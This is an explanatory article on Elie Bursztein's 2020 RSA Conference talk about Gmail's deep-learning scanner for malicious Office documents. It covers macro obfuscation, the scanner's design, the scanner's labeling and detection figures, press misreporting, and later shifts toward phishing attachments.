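# Elie Bursztein's 2020 RSA talk on Gmail's deep-learning scanner for malicious documents

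## The talk and the threat it described

On 25 February 2020, the security researcher Elie Bursztein gave a talk on how criminals were using ordinary-looking documents to attack users of Gmail, Google's email service. He spoke at the RSA Conference, a large annual computer security meeting in San Francisco. His talk, *Malicious Documents Trends: a Gmail Perspective* (2020), also introduced a scanner that Gmail had added at the end of 2019 to catch such files. The scanner used deep learning, a kind of AI in which a layered network of simple computing units learns from large numbers of examples. Google published a blog post about the scanner the same day, *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). The conference ran from Monday 24 to Friday 28 February (RSA Conference, 2020), and the T in the session's code, HTA-T10, appears to stand for Tuesday, which was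 the 25th.

When he gave the talk, Bursztein led Google's security and anti-abuse research. According to his website, he joined Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in 2023 and is now a Distinguished Research Scientist there, leading work on AI for cybersecurity.

Most of the numbers below come from Google, because nobody else can see Gmail's traffic. Outside companies or a later academic paper allow a rough check in a few places.

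### Malicious documents, macros and signatures

A malicious document is a Word file, spreadsheet, PDF or similar file built to harm whoever opens it. Besides text and pictures, an Office document can contain macros, small programs that people normally use to automate chores such as formatting a monthly report. A macro can also run commands on the computer, so an attacker can write one that downloads and starts malware, software made to spy, steal or destroy. PDFs can carry small programs too. Some malicious documents need no macro and instead take advantage of a flaw in the program that opens them, a method security researchers call an exploit.

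Gmail's own rules are part of the reason attackers often don't simply email a harmful program. Google (2017) announced that Gmail blocks high-risk file types, including executable files (ordinary programs). Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020), including Bursztein, note in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* that this leaves attackers mainly with compressed files and documents. In a later talk, *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, Bursztein (2023) went further, saying that the ban gives attackers an incentive to find ways to exploit document formats.

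Gmail can hardly ban documents as well. The security company Trustwave suggested that organizations consider a narrower measure, quarantining incoming Word files with macros, but called it "tricky" because some legitimate files contain macros. A mail service therefore has to tell harmful documents from harmless ones. The traditional tool for this is the signature, a fixed pattern taken from known malware that a scanner looks for in new files.

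An invented example shows how a signature fails. Suppose a mail service wants to block a macro that only displays the word "picnic". An analyst writes a signature that matches any document whose code contains that word. The macro's author then stores "pic" and "nic" separately and adds an instruction that joins them when the macro runs. The person who opens the document still sees "picnic", but the scanner finds no match because the full word no longer appears in the file.

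The analyst can write a second signature for the two pieces, but the author can then switch to "pi", "cn" and "ic". A six-letter word has five places to cut, and the author can use or skip each one, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to break it up. For a twenty-letter command, the count is 2¹⁹ − 1, or 524,287. A shorter signature such as "nic" would match many of the variants, but it would also match innocent code that contains "technical" or "clinic".

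Rewriting code in this way, so that it does the same thing but is hard for people and scanners to recognize, is called obfuscation. The real samples on Bursztein's slides went further than cutting up words. In one, the attacker hid the important commands under filler text that the macro removed as it ran, and added sums whose results the macro never used. This padding doesn't change what the program does, but it changes the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that scanners can use as a fingerprint. In another sample, the attacker moved part of the malware from the macro into the cells of an Excel sheet.

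Hackers also used these methods outside mass-market crime. Bursztein began with a case from October 2019, in which Primitive Bear, a hacking group he described as sponsored by Russia, sent obfuscated Office documents to targets in Ukraine.

### How much malware, and how fast it changed

Gmail's malware scanner was processing more than 300 billion attachments a week, by Google's count. That figure covers all attachments, the great majority of them presumably harmless, so it measures workload rather than danger. Spread evenly over a week, it comes to about half a million a second. Bursztein's slides put the load at "millions of documents" each second, several times that average, though he may have had peak hours in mind. At either rate, Gmail has only milliseconds to scan each file.

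Malicious documents made up 58% of the malware aimed at Gmail users. PortSwigger's *Detection rate of adversarial attacks rises by 150%*, a news report on the talk, puts Office files at 56% of total malware volume and PDFs at 2%. In his 2023 talk, Bursztein gave the Office share as 54%, labelled it an estimate for the end of 2019, and did not explain the difference. Google can count only the malware it recognized, at the time or later, so these percentages exclude malicious files it never detected.

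The most important statistic behind the new scanner was that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next. Google did not define "differ", which matters because an attacker can produce a new file each time by adding a few useless calculations to every copy, without changing the attack. If Google compared exact files, much of the 63% could be cosmetic changes like these, which defeat a fingerprint but not necessarily a well-chosen signature.

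Simoiu and colleagues provide some evidence that the turnover went beyond trivial edits. They studied about 680 million emails that Gmail had flagged as malware between April and August 2020 and grouped them into campaigns by similar content, so a trivial edit should not usually count as a new campaign. They found about 1.7 million malware campaigns, of which 89% lasted a single day and 99% sent fewer than 1,000 emails. Their explanation is that attackers were probably reconfiguring their campaigns to escape detection. These data also come from Gmail and cover all malware, not only documents, and Simoiu and colleagues warn against applying the results beyond the COVID-19 period. The findings do fit what Bursztein described in February.

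Volume was as unstable as content, and Bursztein said a threefold variation from day to day was normal. He blamed some of the largest bursts on botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely. His example was Necurs, which had infected more than nine million computers according to Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network*. He said that in 2016 Necurs alone was sending 100 million samples a day of Locky, a piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to release them).

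An outside estimate from the time is close to Bursztein's. Weaver (2016), in *Necur Botnet Spreading Locky Ransomware*, drew on the security company Proofpoint and reported 80 to 100 million emails a day. The traffic also stopped and started abruptly. Gheorghe (2016), in *New massive spam wave spreads Locky*, described weeks of silence and then a spike from 21 June. Security researchers at Talos saw Locky fade late that year as Necurs slowed down, then return the following April. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the botnet on 10 March 2020, two weeks after Bursztein's talk (Shadowserver, *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet?*).

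Necurs is not an ideal example of malicious documents, though, because many of the 100 million daily samples were probably not Office documents. Talos described Locky as an early user of script files that Windows runs directly, and the emails in Weaver's report carried zip files disguised as invoices.

Emotet, another botnet, is a better example because its operators relied on Office and PDF files for the initial infection. Simoiu and colleagues counted fewer than 500,000 malware emails a week to Gmail users before 20 July 2020. After Emotet returned, the weekly count peaked at 224 million. This is another reason to treat the 56% as a snapshot, since one botnet's return or absence could change it substantially.

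### Kits for sale

The people who sent the emails did not need skill to produce much of this variety. Bursztein reported that black-market sellers routinely offered kits for making weaponized documents, with techniques for evading antivirus software, as an online service for $400 to $5,000.

The source of that price range is unclear. The article that Bursztein cited on the slide, *Old Phantom Crypter upends malicious document tools* by the security company Sophos, prices the kit in its title at $199 a month and ranks that among the most expensive on the market. Another Sophos post puts a rival kit, Threadkit, at around $800, which is within the range. Any of these prices was small for a criminal business.

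Sophos also found that the trade was concentrated, which the slides left out. Near the end of 2018, the four leading kits accounted for more than 75% of the malicious-document attacks that Sophos tracked, and Threadkit alone had produced about a third of the files in the company's analysis. The Old Phantom Crypter had perhaps 100 customers. In principle, this concentration helps defenders, because documents from one kit tend to share recognizable traits, and a signature for those traits can block attacks from many customers at once. But Sophos found that it did not help for long, because around the start of 2019 kit makers replaced both their exploits and the kits themselves, and previously dominant products disappeared.

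### Who received the documents

Bursztein's slides also rank the targets of these files, but without numbers. The rankings seem to run from least to most targeted. Organizations are listed in the order education, companies, nonprofits, government. Gedeon's *Google uses AI to crush malware hiding in Gmail attachments* supports that reading with figures that appear to come from an interview Bursztein gave to Wired magazine. Companies and nonprofits were three times as likely as other organizations to be targets, and government institutions were five times as likely. "Other organizations" would then mean mainly schools and universities, although Gedeon does not say so.

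If the same order holds on the other slides, the most targeted industries were transportation, utilities and manufacturing, and the least targeted were education, finance and insurance, and health care. Finance's low position is surprising, but without numbers it is impossible to tell whether the gaps between industries were large or trivial. Among the ten countries on the slide, Norway, Great Britain, Finland and the United States would be at the top, and Indonesia, Russia and Germany at the bottom.

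The later paper by Simoiu and colleagues gives figures by country, but it counts malware emails to consumer accounts without adjusting for how many people in each country use Gmail. The United States received 51.2% of them, the United Kingdom 13.2% and Australia 6.5%. India received only 0.8%, and Finland received 0.7%, a very high share for its small population. These figures are at least compatible with Bursztein's talk. Norway, apparently first in his ranking, is not in the paper's top ten, as one might expect of a small country in a count of raw volume.

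### Why known samples were not enough

Before a scanner that depends on known samples can recognize a new malicious document, someone has to obtain a copy, confirm that it is harmful, find a pattern that identifies it without matching innocent files, and send that pattern, or signature, to the scanners. Until then, the document gets through unless some other protection stops it. When most campaigns last one day, a signature that takes a day to prepare protects almost nobody from the campaign that prompted it. It may still catch later documents that reuse the same code, which is one reason signatures remained useful.

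Each hour of delay does more harm when malware arrives in bursts. At the rate Bursztein gave for Necurs, 100 million samples a day, about four million go out every hour. A quiet spell beforehand also helps attackers, because analysts have had no recent samples to study and the attackers have had time to prepare something new. RSA Conference's session description advised attendees to know the term "fully undetectable documents", which the security industry uses for files that scanners do not flag. An attacker who starts a burst with such a file can keep sending it until scanners have a working signature.

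New malicious documents have more in common with old ones than their purpose, which gives a scanner a way to anticipate them. Obfuscation doesn't change what the code does, and the methods of disguise recur, such as breaking up text that a macro reassembles as it runs. Google's new scanner was an attempt to learn these patterns from past examples so that it could recognize a malicious document that no analyst had yet seen.

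## How the scanner works with Gmail's other detectors

Gmail's document scanner does most of its work on a file before applying deep learning. Bursztein's diagram of the scanner has eight labels, only one of which is "Machine Learning". Nearly all the others concern opening the document, extracting its code and undoing the attacker's obfuscation. Google uses a separate document analyzer for each file type to do this work.

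The diagram labels the parts without explaining them, but most of the labels are standard programming terms. One real sample from the slides, the macro with its commands under filler text, shows what each part would have to do.

### From attachment to verdict

If that macro arrives in a Word file, the document analyzer has to find it among the file's other contents. Parsers then process the code. A parser is a program that applies a programming language's grammar to text, much as a reader picks out the verb and object of a sentence.

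The result is an abstract syntax tree (AST in the diagram). One line of the sample replaces the filler "UEAOXJSPZOCg" in a piece of text with the letter "t". In the tree, that line becomes a replace instruction with a branch each for the text, the filler and the letter. The tree leaves out spacing and layout. A program can then check things that are hard to check in raw text, such as whether the macro uses a value it calculates. The sample adds 1418, 1239, 1546, 521 and 1029 and stores the total under a name that no other line mentions. An analyzer can drop that line and any other unused sum the attacker puts in the next copy.

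The tree doesn't show what the macro is for, because the macro assembles its dangerous commands only as it runs. Finding them requires running the code. A transpiler translates code from one programming language into another, here presumably into a form that Google can run without starting Word. In supervised execution, another program controls the code as it runs and can record each result and block any harmful effects.

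Running the sample exposes its commands. The macro applies six replacements to one piece of text. Three look for filler that isn't there and change nothing, and the others supply missing letters to produce "WScript.Shell", the name of a Windows component that can start programs. Another piece of text becomes a web address preceded by "mshta", a genuine Windows program that can run applications from the internet. The macro then uses WScript.Shell to run the mshta command.

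Some malicious code writes new code as it runs. Many programming languages have a command called "eval" for running such text, and Bursztein's diagram includes a feedback loop for it. The parsers have not yet processed the new code, so the scanner presumably sends it back through the same steps. An attacker can nest several layers of code, and each pass through the loop removes one. The scanner has only milliseconds per file, so it must limit the number of passes, though the slides don't give a limit.

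The invented "picnic" macro shows why this preparation is worthwhile. A model that received the raw code would need enough examples to learn that all 31 ways of splitting the word are equivalent. After the code is simplified, the model has only one version to learn, and the attacker's easiest tricks have much less effect on its input.

Simplifying a macro too much can also remove evidence, because obfuscation itself suggests an attack. Few people add filler to a macro that formats a monthly report. Google listed "identifying common attack patterns" among the analyzer's tasks, so the model may receive some information about how the attacker hid the code. But obfuscation alone doesn't prove that code is malicious. Zhu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that makers of legitimate software also obfuscate their programs to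 protect their intellectual property.

Feature extractors turn the analyzer's findings into features, the numbers a model uses to estimate whether the document is malicious. Google didn't list its features, but plausible ones for a macro would be whether it starts another program, whether it contacts a web address, and how many of its values it never uses.

In his 2023 talk, Bursztein showed a simpler diagram without the transpiler, the supervised execution or the feedback loop. He labelled it a "functional view", so he may only have left those parts out of the diagram, or Google may have dropped them by then.

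### The model and its upkeep

Bursztein said in 2023 that he thought documents suited this kind of AI because they have a lot of structure, AI had already done well at completing code and understanding text, and Google could collect plenty of examples.

Google built the model with TensorFlow, its free software library for machine learning, and trained it with TensorFlow Extended (TFX). Product teams across Google use TFX to manage the whole process of building and running a model, according to *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* by Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021). In a simple TFX pipeline, one component imports the data, another trains the model and a third puts it into service. Fuller versions also check the data for errors and test each new model before release.

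That routine matters because a malware model trained only once soon goes out of date. Bursztein made this point in *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a post based on his 2018 RSA Conference talk. He wrote that a cat classifier can use the same photographs for years, but an attack classifier needs fresh examples and automatic retraining. At the time, 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked differed from those of the day before. The later figure of 63% covers only documents. He added that the new attachments were variations of recent attacks, so a regularly retrained model could still block them.

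How often Google retrained the document scanner is unknown. Xin and colleagues studied 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google over four months and found that the average pipeline updated its model seven times a day. Only one retraining in four led to a release. Some new models were not released because they were no better than the old one or failed a check. The products named in the study include advertising, video recommendations and maps, so the figures show that TFX made frequent retraining possible but may not describe Gmail.

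### Between antivirus software and the sandbox

Gmail already had other ways to catch malicious documents. Bursztein placed them on a chart of attack types against the total cost of detection, though he gave no figures for the cost. Traditional antivirus programs, which handle bulk malware, were at the low end. Sandboxes were at the high end, for the most capable hacking groups and for "0day" attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. He marked a gap between the two, roughly where the chart has advanced obfuscation, and the new scanner was meant to fill it. These categories overlap in practice, since the state-sponsored hackers of Primitive Bear also used obfuscation.

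A sandbox takes a lot of computing power because it has to imitate a recipient's whole computer. According to Google's *Gmail Security Sandbox overview*, it opens the attachment in a virtual environment and checks for signs such as attempts to change system files, connections to suspicious servers and malware downloads. Google introduced a test version in April 2019, only months before the document scanner. According to Google's *Increase email security with the security sandbox for Gmail beta* (2019), the test version was available to organizations on two enterprise plans, was off by default and could delay mail by a few minutes. Google's *Set up rules to detect harmful attachments* now puts the delay at up to three minutes. The sandbox is now also available on some business plans but is still off by default.

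Gmail cannot sandbox every attachment because sandboxing takes minutes. At half a million attachments a second, Google would need about 90 million virtual computers running at once if each file occupied one for three minutes, and five million even if each file took only ten seconds. Bursztein therefore described sandboxes as a supplement that Gmail uses when needed, and mentioned them in connection with users and organizations at risk of targeted attack.

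The document scanner had to classify files in milliseconds. If supervised execution works as its name suggests, it runs only the macro, not the rest of the computer, and so provides some of the benefit of a sandbox with a small fraction of the computation. Running macros by themselves would not expose exploits that need no macro.

### How Gmail combines the verdicts

The document scanner runs in parallel with Gmail's existing scanners, and a decision engine combines all the results into one verdict. Google called this combination a cornerstone of its defense in depth, the use of several different protections so that an attacker must get past all of them. Bursztein had recommended the same approach in his earlier post, arguing that attackers will eventually find a way around any model. He also advised watching for a sudden drop in detected attacks or a jump in user complaints, since either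 can mean that a model has stopped working.

Using several scanners helps only to the extent that they miss different files. Two scanners that each miss one malicious document in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same documents. Zhu and colleagues tracked 65 antivirus engines and found that some groups of engines gave strongly correlated verdicts. A new scanner's value to Gmail therefore depends less on how many malicious documents it catches in total than on its incremental coverage, the number it catches that every other scanner misses.

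How the decision engine combines the scanners' results is not public. It can't be a simple majority vote, because Bursztein credits the document scanner in his 2023 slides with keeping some malicious documents out of inboxes by itself. A rule that lets one scanner block a file can stop malicious documents that the other scanners miss, but it also lets one scanner's mistake block a harmless document.

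Bursztein's diagram of the whole system also includes a policy engine, which he again doesn't explain. It may apply fixed rules, such as Gmail's ban on executable files. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later tool for identifying file types, mentions this ban. Such rules apply whether or not a particular file is malicious, which would be a reason to keep them separate from the decision engine.

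### Deciding which documents were malicious

Google needs a large set of documents correctly labeled as harmful or harmless to train and test a model like this one. Machine-learning researchers call the correct labels ground truth. Ordinary people can label pictures of animals, but they can't reliably label malicious documents, because malware authors try to make their files look innocent. Using the verdicts of existing scanners as labels has a serious drawback, because a model trained to agree with those scanners could learn their mistakes too.

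Bursztein said there was "no silver bullet" and described a combination of methods. One was to rescan old documents. According to his slide, this lets the various scanners correct their false positives, or harmless files they had wrongly flagged. The delay should also help catch missed malware, since a scanner may recognize in March a malicious document it passed in February.

Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows programs that were new to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, and had them rescanned every day for more than a year. Verdicts changed mainly because the engines were updated, but more than half of the changes were reversed the next day. After 50 days, all the engines had settled on the verdicts they would keep for the rest of the study for only about 9% of the files. Waiting longer did not reliably make individual engines' labels steadier,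 although requiring several engines to agree did help. The study covered programs, not Office files, and Gmail's own scanners may be less erratic, but the results are a good reason not to rely on rescanning alone.

Google also ran extra sandbox scans on suspicious documents and on "a large subset" of documents. If it scanned only files that already looked suspicious, it would rarely discover an attack that had fooled every scanner. These scans can take minutes because they don't have to hold up an email.

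The remaining method was clustering, in which a program groups similar documents. Bursztein called his version "deep-clustering", which suggests that a neural network judged the similarity. People can't review millions of files one at a time, but they can work out which label is wrong in a group where nearly every document has one label and a few have the other. But in the earlier post, Bursztein had warned that overly broad groups cause good content to be marked as bad, while narrow ones yield too few examples.

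Bursztein's example of a mistake found this way was a model that treated ".dll" in a document's code as a sign that the document was malicious. A DLL, or dynamic-link library, is a file of ready-made code that Windows programs share. Malicious macros often use DLLs to reach Windows functions, for instance to download a file, so the association was probably real in the training data. But plenty of harmless macros use DLLs too, and the model wrongly applied the association to them, which Bursztein called an incorrect extrapolation. The slide doesn't include how many harmless documents the error affected or how Google corrected it.

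### Details Google did not publish

Neither the slides nor the blog post describes the model's architecture, such as the type of neural network or its size. They also leave out the training data, including how many documents Google used, how old they were and what share was malicious. *MEADE* (2018), a research paper on detecting malicious email attachments with machine learning, gives more detail. It reports datasets of several million Office documents and several million archives such as zip files, and compares classifiers and kinds of features. Google had a reason to say less, because attackers could use a detailed description to design documents that evade the scanner.

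The most important omission is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that the scanner wrongly flags. A high detection rate alone doesn't make a scanner useful, since one that flagged every file would catch all the malware. Even a tiny false-positive rate matters at Gmail's scale. If one attachment in a hundred were an Office document, Gmail would handle three billion of them a week, and a rate of one in 100,000 would affect about 30,000 harmless documents. Publishing the rate would have given attackers little help, and without it nobody outside Google can judge whether the extra detections justify the false alarms.

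Bursztein returned to the subject in January 2022 as a guest on Google's Cloud Security Podcast. The show notes list questions, but not his answers, about scanning documents in milliseconds, whether hand-written rules could have done the job, and why Google reanalyzes old samples.

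## How much the scanner added, and how the press reported it

Google reported that the document scanner, in its first months, increased Gmail's daily detection of Office documents containing malicious scripts by 10%, and by 150% during what the company called "adversarial, bursty attacks". Bursztein's slides gave the same figures ("~10% consistently and 150+% at peak"), with a chart covering 28 January to 24 February 2020.

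### What the 10% and the 150% measure

The chart divides the detected documents into those that only the new scanner caught, those that only other scanners caught, and those that both caught. Its vertical scale runs to 200%, and shares of a total can't exceed 100%, so Bursztein must have used some other base, most likely the number of documents that Gmail's other scanners caught. He didn't state the base, and the calculations below depend on this assumption.

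Suppose the other scanners catch 1,000 malicious documents on an ordinary day. The new scanner adds 100 that they all missed, for a total of 1,100. Those 100 documents are 10% of the old total but 9.1% of the new one. At the peak, the new scanner adds 1,500 documents to the other scanners' 1,000, so its additions make up 60% of the 2,500 caught.

The chart's scale leaves some doubt about the peak. If Bursztein stacked the three groups, a gain of 150% would reach 250%, well above the top of the chart, so he may have plotted the groups separately or cut off the peak. Alternatively, 150% may have been the height of the whole stack, in which case the scanner added only 500 documents to the 1,000. Google's statement that the scanner "improved our detection rate by 150%" supports the larger gain.

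Both percentages measure the increase in detections, not the share of all malicious documents that Gmail catches. That share can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many get past every scanner. Google would have reported the same 10% gain whether Gmail was catching most malicious documents or few of them. If 1,200 arrived on the ordinary day, the extra 100 detections raised the share caught from 83% to 92% and halved the number that got through. If 11,000 arrived, the share rose from 9% to 10%, and 9,900 still got through.

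The gain implies that the older scanners together missed at least one malicious document in eleven, since they caught 1,000 out of at least 1,100. In his 2023 talk, Bursztein said that in 2019 some scanning engines missed more than 25% of malicious Office documents. Both figures can be true because one engine often catches what another misses.

This reasoning assumes the extra documents were malicious. No other scanner had flagged them, so some could have been false alarms. Google would have had to find those through its later rescans and sandbox checks.

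Bursztein gave no counts, so the peak could mean 1,500 extra documents on top of 1,000, or 15 on top of 10. His word "consistently" suggests that 10% was the figure for an ordinary day, not the average over the whole period. If the other scanners caught the same number every day, 27 days at 10% and one at 150% would average 15%.

Bursztein gave gains of 10.5% and 14.5% for two file types, which the slide's text doesn't name. Both are above 10%, so if the scanner handled only these two types, the "about 10%" figure was rounded down and most of the documents were of the type with the 10.5% gain.

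### What reporters did with the figures

Most reporters worked from Google's blog post, and several left out the conditions attached to its numbers. Google had written that Gmail's existing machine-learning models, together with its other protections, help block more than 99.9% of threats. The news site TechNadu applied that figure to document attachments in the headline of Toulas's *Google Claims Gmail Can Now Detect 99.9% of Malicious Document Attachments*, though the article itself correctly applies it to threats in general.

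Google was already using the 99.9% figure before the document scanner launched, so it can't be a measure of the scanner. Kumaran (2019) gave the same figure that February in *Spam does not bring us joy*, for spam, phishing and malware combined. This combined figure is a very poor measure of how well Gmail blocks malicious documents. If one threat in 2,000 were a malicious document, Gmail could let all of them through and still block 99.95% of threats, provided it caught everything else.

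The news site Pure AI mistakenly credited the document scanner with blocking 100 million extra spam messages a day. In the same 2019 announcement, Kumaran reported that number for new spam filters, which caught messages made of images, emails with hidden content, and mail from newly created domains. Google built both the spam filters and the document scanner with TensorFlow, which probably caused the mix-up. At the time of Kumaran's post, Google was still only experimenting with TensorFlow for detecting malware in Gmail.

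Reporters also applied Google's 63% figure too broadly. Google had said that 63% of the malicious documents it blocked differed from day to day. Schoon, in *Gmail gets better at detecting malicious documents* for 9to5Google, mentioned the 300 billion attachments that Gmail scans each week and added that 63% of "that content" changes daily. That would be 189 billion attachments, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Input's *Google is stopping more malicious documents with machine learning* applied the 63% to all scanned documents, and Paganini (2020), in *Data on Detection of Malicious Documents in Gmail are impressive*, applied it to all blocked threats.

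The most misleading change was to the 150% figure. Input reported that the scanner had improved Gmail's "overall detection rate" by that much, which would mean Gmail was catching two and a half times as much as before. Toulas also left out the bursts, and so reported that detection performance rose by 150% while the number of detections rose by 10%, without explaining how both could be true. Neowin's *Gmail's malware scanner adds deep learning to block malicious Office documents* made the same omission and credited the 99.9% to a scanner launched late in 2019.

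Other reports were more careful. Arghire's SecurityWeek article, *Google Boosts Detection of Malicious Documents in Gmail*, kept every condition. BGR's *Gmail Got An Awesome New Feature You Might Never Notice* got the main figures right, largely by quoting Google at length. PortSwigger reported the 10% and 150% figures accurately but wrote that blocked documents "vary by 63% each day", which is hard to interpret. Thurrott's *Gmail’s New Deep Learning Models Protect Better Against Malicious Office Documents* also kept the burst condition, but gave Office files as 56% of malicious documents, when they were 56% of all malware and about 97% of malicious documents.

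According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *How Google Is Stopping Malicious Office Docs From Targeting Gmail Users*, the 56% covered only "recent weeks", a detail PC Magazine's reporter took from the talk.

None of these reports included a test of Google's claims, and a test would have been difficult. A reporter could have emailed sample malware to a Gmail account, but the result would only have shown whether Gmail blocked it, not which scanner caught it.

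### The figures for 2021

At the International Cybersecurity Forum in 2023, Bursztein presented results for all of 2021. The document scanner alone caught an average of 36.1% of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected. Both it and at least one other scanner caught 52.2%, and only other scanners caught the remaining 11.7%.

These three shares add up to 100%, so their base is everything Gmail detected. Comparing them with the 2020 figure requires converting them into a gain over the other scanners. Those caught 52.2% + 11.7% = 63.9% of the total, and the new scanner alone caught the other 36.1%, a gain of 36.1/63.9, or about 56%. Bursztein's slide also gives a "178% peak increase", which is presumably a gain over the other scanners, since a share of the total can't exceed 100%. If so, the new scanner alone caught 64% of the documents detected at the peak.

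The new scanner added 10% to the other scanners' detections in early 2020 and 56% in the 2021 figures. Its share of all detections rose from 9.1% to 36.1%. Both increases look large, but Bursztein's 2020 chart covers four weeks, while the later figures cover a year. Google's 10% was also for Office documents with malicious scripts, while the 2021 figures are for malicious Office documents generally. Google had improved the scanner in the meantime, but its other scanners may have changed too. If Google had retired one or stopped updating it, the new scanner's share would have risen even if the new scanner hadn't improved.

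The attacks were different as well, but the Emotet botnet probably explains little of the change because it was inactive for most of both periods. It stopped sending email in early February 2020 and stayed quiet for more than five months, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Police and other authorities shut it down in January 2021, and it did not return until mid-November.

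The 2021 split gives a rough estimate of how many documents escaped every scanner, based on a method ecologists use to count animals. For every 100 documents Gmail detected, the other scanners caught 63.9, and the new scanner also caught 52.2 of those, or 82%. If it also caught 82% of the documents the others missed, its 36.1 solo detections came from about 44 such documents, and about eight escaped every scanner. The true number was probably higher, because a document disguised well enough to fool several scanners is likely to be harder for the new one to catch too.

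Bursztein acknowledged that attackers sometimes evaded the scanner, which one slide apparently calls by an internal name, VaXeN. It missed 11.7% of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected that year, and Gmail caught those only because it also ran other scanners.

He also showed hourly charts from December 2021 to explain where the extra detections came from. On 1 December, the document scanner blocked attacks before the other scanners caught up, so some of the detections it made alone were only earlier than theirs. Early detection is still useful because most campaigns last only a day. On 5 and 6 December, the scanner caught variations of malicious Excel files that evaded the others. Bursztein chose these days, and his slides don't give the number of documents or how often such days occurred.

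### Emotet's Excel files

Bursztein's most specific example was Emotet. Its earlier campaigns mostly used macros written in VBA (Visual Basic for Applications), the usual language for Office macros. When Emotet returned in late 2021, its operators also began using Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind that Excel still supported. The instructions in these macros sit in the cells of a sheet, where attackers can spread them out to make them harder to find.

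Google had to extend the document scanner to classify these files accurately. Bursztein said that days after Google launched the improved Excel analyzer, Emotet sent more than 300,000 Excel files that evaded Gmail's other scanners. He dated this to 14–20 January 2022.

Outside researchers confirm the general picture. *Emotet Is Not Dead (Yet)*, a report by threat analysts at the software company VMware, describes a campaign that began on 11 January 2022 and peaked the next day, mainly against customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. VMware collected 186 Excel files from the campaign and found heavily obfuscated Excel 4.0 macros that downloaded Emotet. Criminals had already used this technique to spread other malware, but it was new for Emotet.

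Bursztein's dates don't quite match Unit 42's. Unit 42 found that Emotet's emails mainly contained links to fake complaint pages until 20 January, and that Excel attachments returned on the 21st, the day after Bursztein's week ended. People who followed the links downloaded an Excel file from a website, so a scanner for email attachments would not have checked it. Gmail may have received attachments that Unit 42 did not, or Bursztein's dates may be slightly early.

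In another slide, Bursztein credits the scanner with blocking most of a large VBA campaign by Emotet on 22–28 January 2022. The year may be a mistake, because the slide appears in a part about 2020, before he discusses Emotet's 2021 shutdown. January 2020 would fit, since Emotet was still active then.

The 300,000 files were a small fraction of the 224 million malware emails that Simoiu and colleagues counted in Gmail's peak week of 2020. But Gmail's other scanners had missed every one of these files, and a single opened attachment can be enough to infect a company. VMware reported that its own analysis product, which also uses AI, identified the malware.

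The episode is weaker evidence that the model could recognize unfamiliar attacks by itself, because Google's engineers had to add support for Excel 4.0 macros to the analyzer before the scanner could catch files that the others did not recognize. They did so just in time. The scanner's coverage also depended on Gmail sending each file to the right analyzer. Google later said that Magika, its tool for identifying file types, let its AI document scanners scan 11% more files, as Cyber Security News reported, but that figure doesn't measure how much more malware they found.

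### From macros to fake sign-in pages

By the 2023 talk, the kind of attack Google had built the scanner to catch was in decline. According to Bursztein, malicious Excel files had dominated early in 2021, malicious Word files had since disappeared, and PDFs now led. These PDFs relied on social engineering, tricking the reader instead of running code. He expected phishing documents, which try to steal passwords, to become "the new king".

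Bursztein said the document scanner had "drastically reduced" the effectiveness of malicious Office documents. He also wrote in his slides that Microsoft was "probably" going to disable Office macros, a change that affected far more people than Gmail's users. Microsoft had announced in October 2021 that it would block Excel 4.0 macros by default, and in February 2022 that it would do the same for VBA macros in files from the internet. He probably hedged because Microsoft rolled back the VBA change and then resumed it in July 2022, as the articles linked on the slide report.

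Blocking macros by default targeted the weakest point in campaigns like Emotet's, their reliance on the victim's help. Emotet's spreadsheets contained instructions to press "Enable Content" so that the macro could run. Under the new default, someone who opens a file from the internet sees a warning that Microsoft has blocked the file's macros, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

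Attackers reacted before Microsoft's change was complete. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that use of VBA and Excel 4.0 macros in the campaigns it tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Attackers switched to Windows shortcut files and container files such as RAR archives. Proofpoint saw this drop in its own data, so Gmail's scanner is unlikely to be the main cause. The scanner may have made macros less worthwhile against Gmail users, but Bursztein gave no figures that separate its effect from Microsoft's.

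Recent data support his prediction about phishing. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) gives the following breakdown of malicious attachments for April to June 2026:

| File type | Share of malicious attachments |
|---|---|
| HTML (web pages) | 38% |
| PDF | 27% |
| Word (DOC/DOCX) | 9% |
| SVG (images that can contain code) | 8% |
| ZIP/GZIP archives | 6% |
| RAR archives | 2% |
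| ICS (calendar invitations) | 2% |
| Other | 8% |

Each month, 94–96% of these attachments were designed to steal passwords, either by linking to a phishing page or by displaying a fake sign-in screen. Traditional malware made up 4–6%. Google's 2020 figure of 56% for Office files was a share of malware, so comparing it with the 9% for Word does not directly measure the decline.

Other companies' estimates vary widely. Barracuda's *The rising threat of email attachments* (2025) reports that HTML files made up more than three-quarters of the malicious files the company detected. The security company Check Point put PDFs at 22% of malicious attachments, according to TechRadar's *Watch out*. Each company sees different customers' mail and decides for itself what counts as malicious. Attachments are now a minority of email threats. In the first quarter of 2026, 78% of the threats Microsoft detected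 relied on links, while malicious attachments and similar payloads had fallen to 13% by February.

Phishers now put QR codes in Word files. Barracuda found that 83% of malicious Microsoft documents contained QR codes leading to phishing sites, and in June 2026 Word files carried 40% of the QR-code attacks that Microsoft detected. Such a document may contain only a picture of the code and instructions to scan it with a phone. It needs no macro, so the parts of Google's 2020 scanner that extracted and simplified code would have nothing to process.

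## The scanner in Bursztein's case for AI-driven defense

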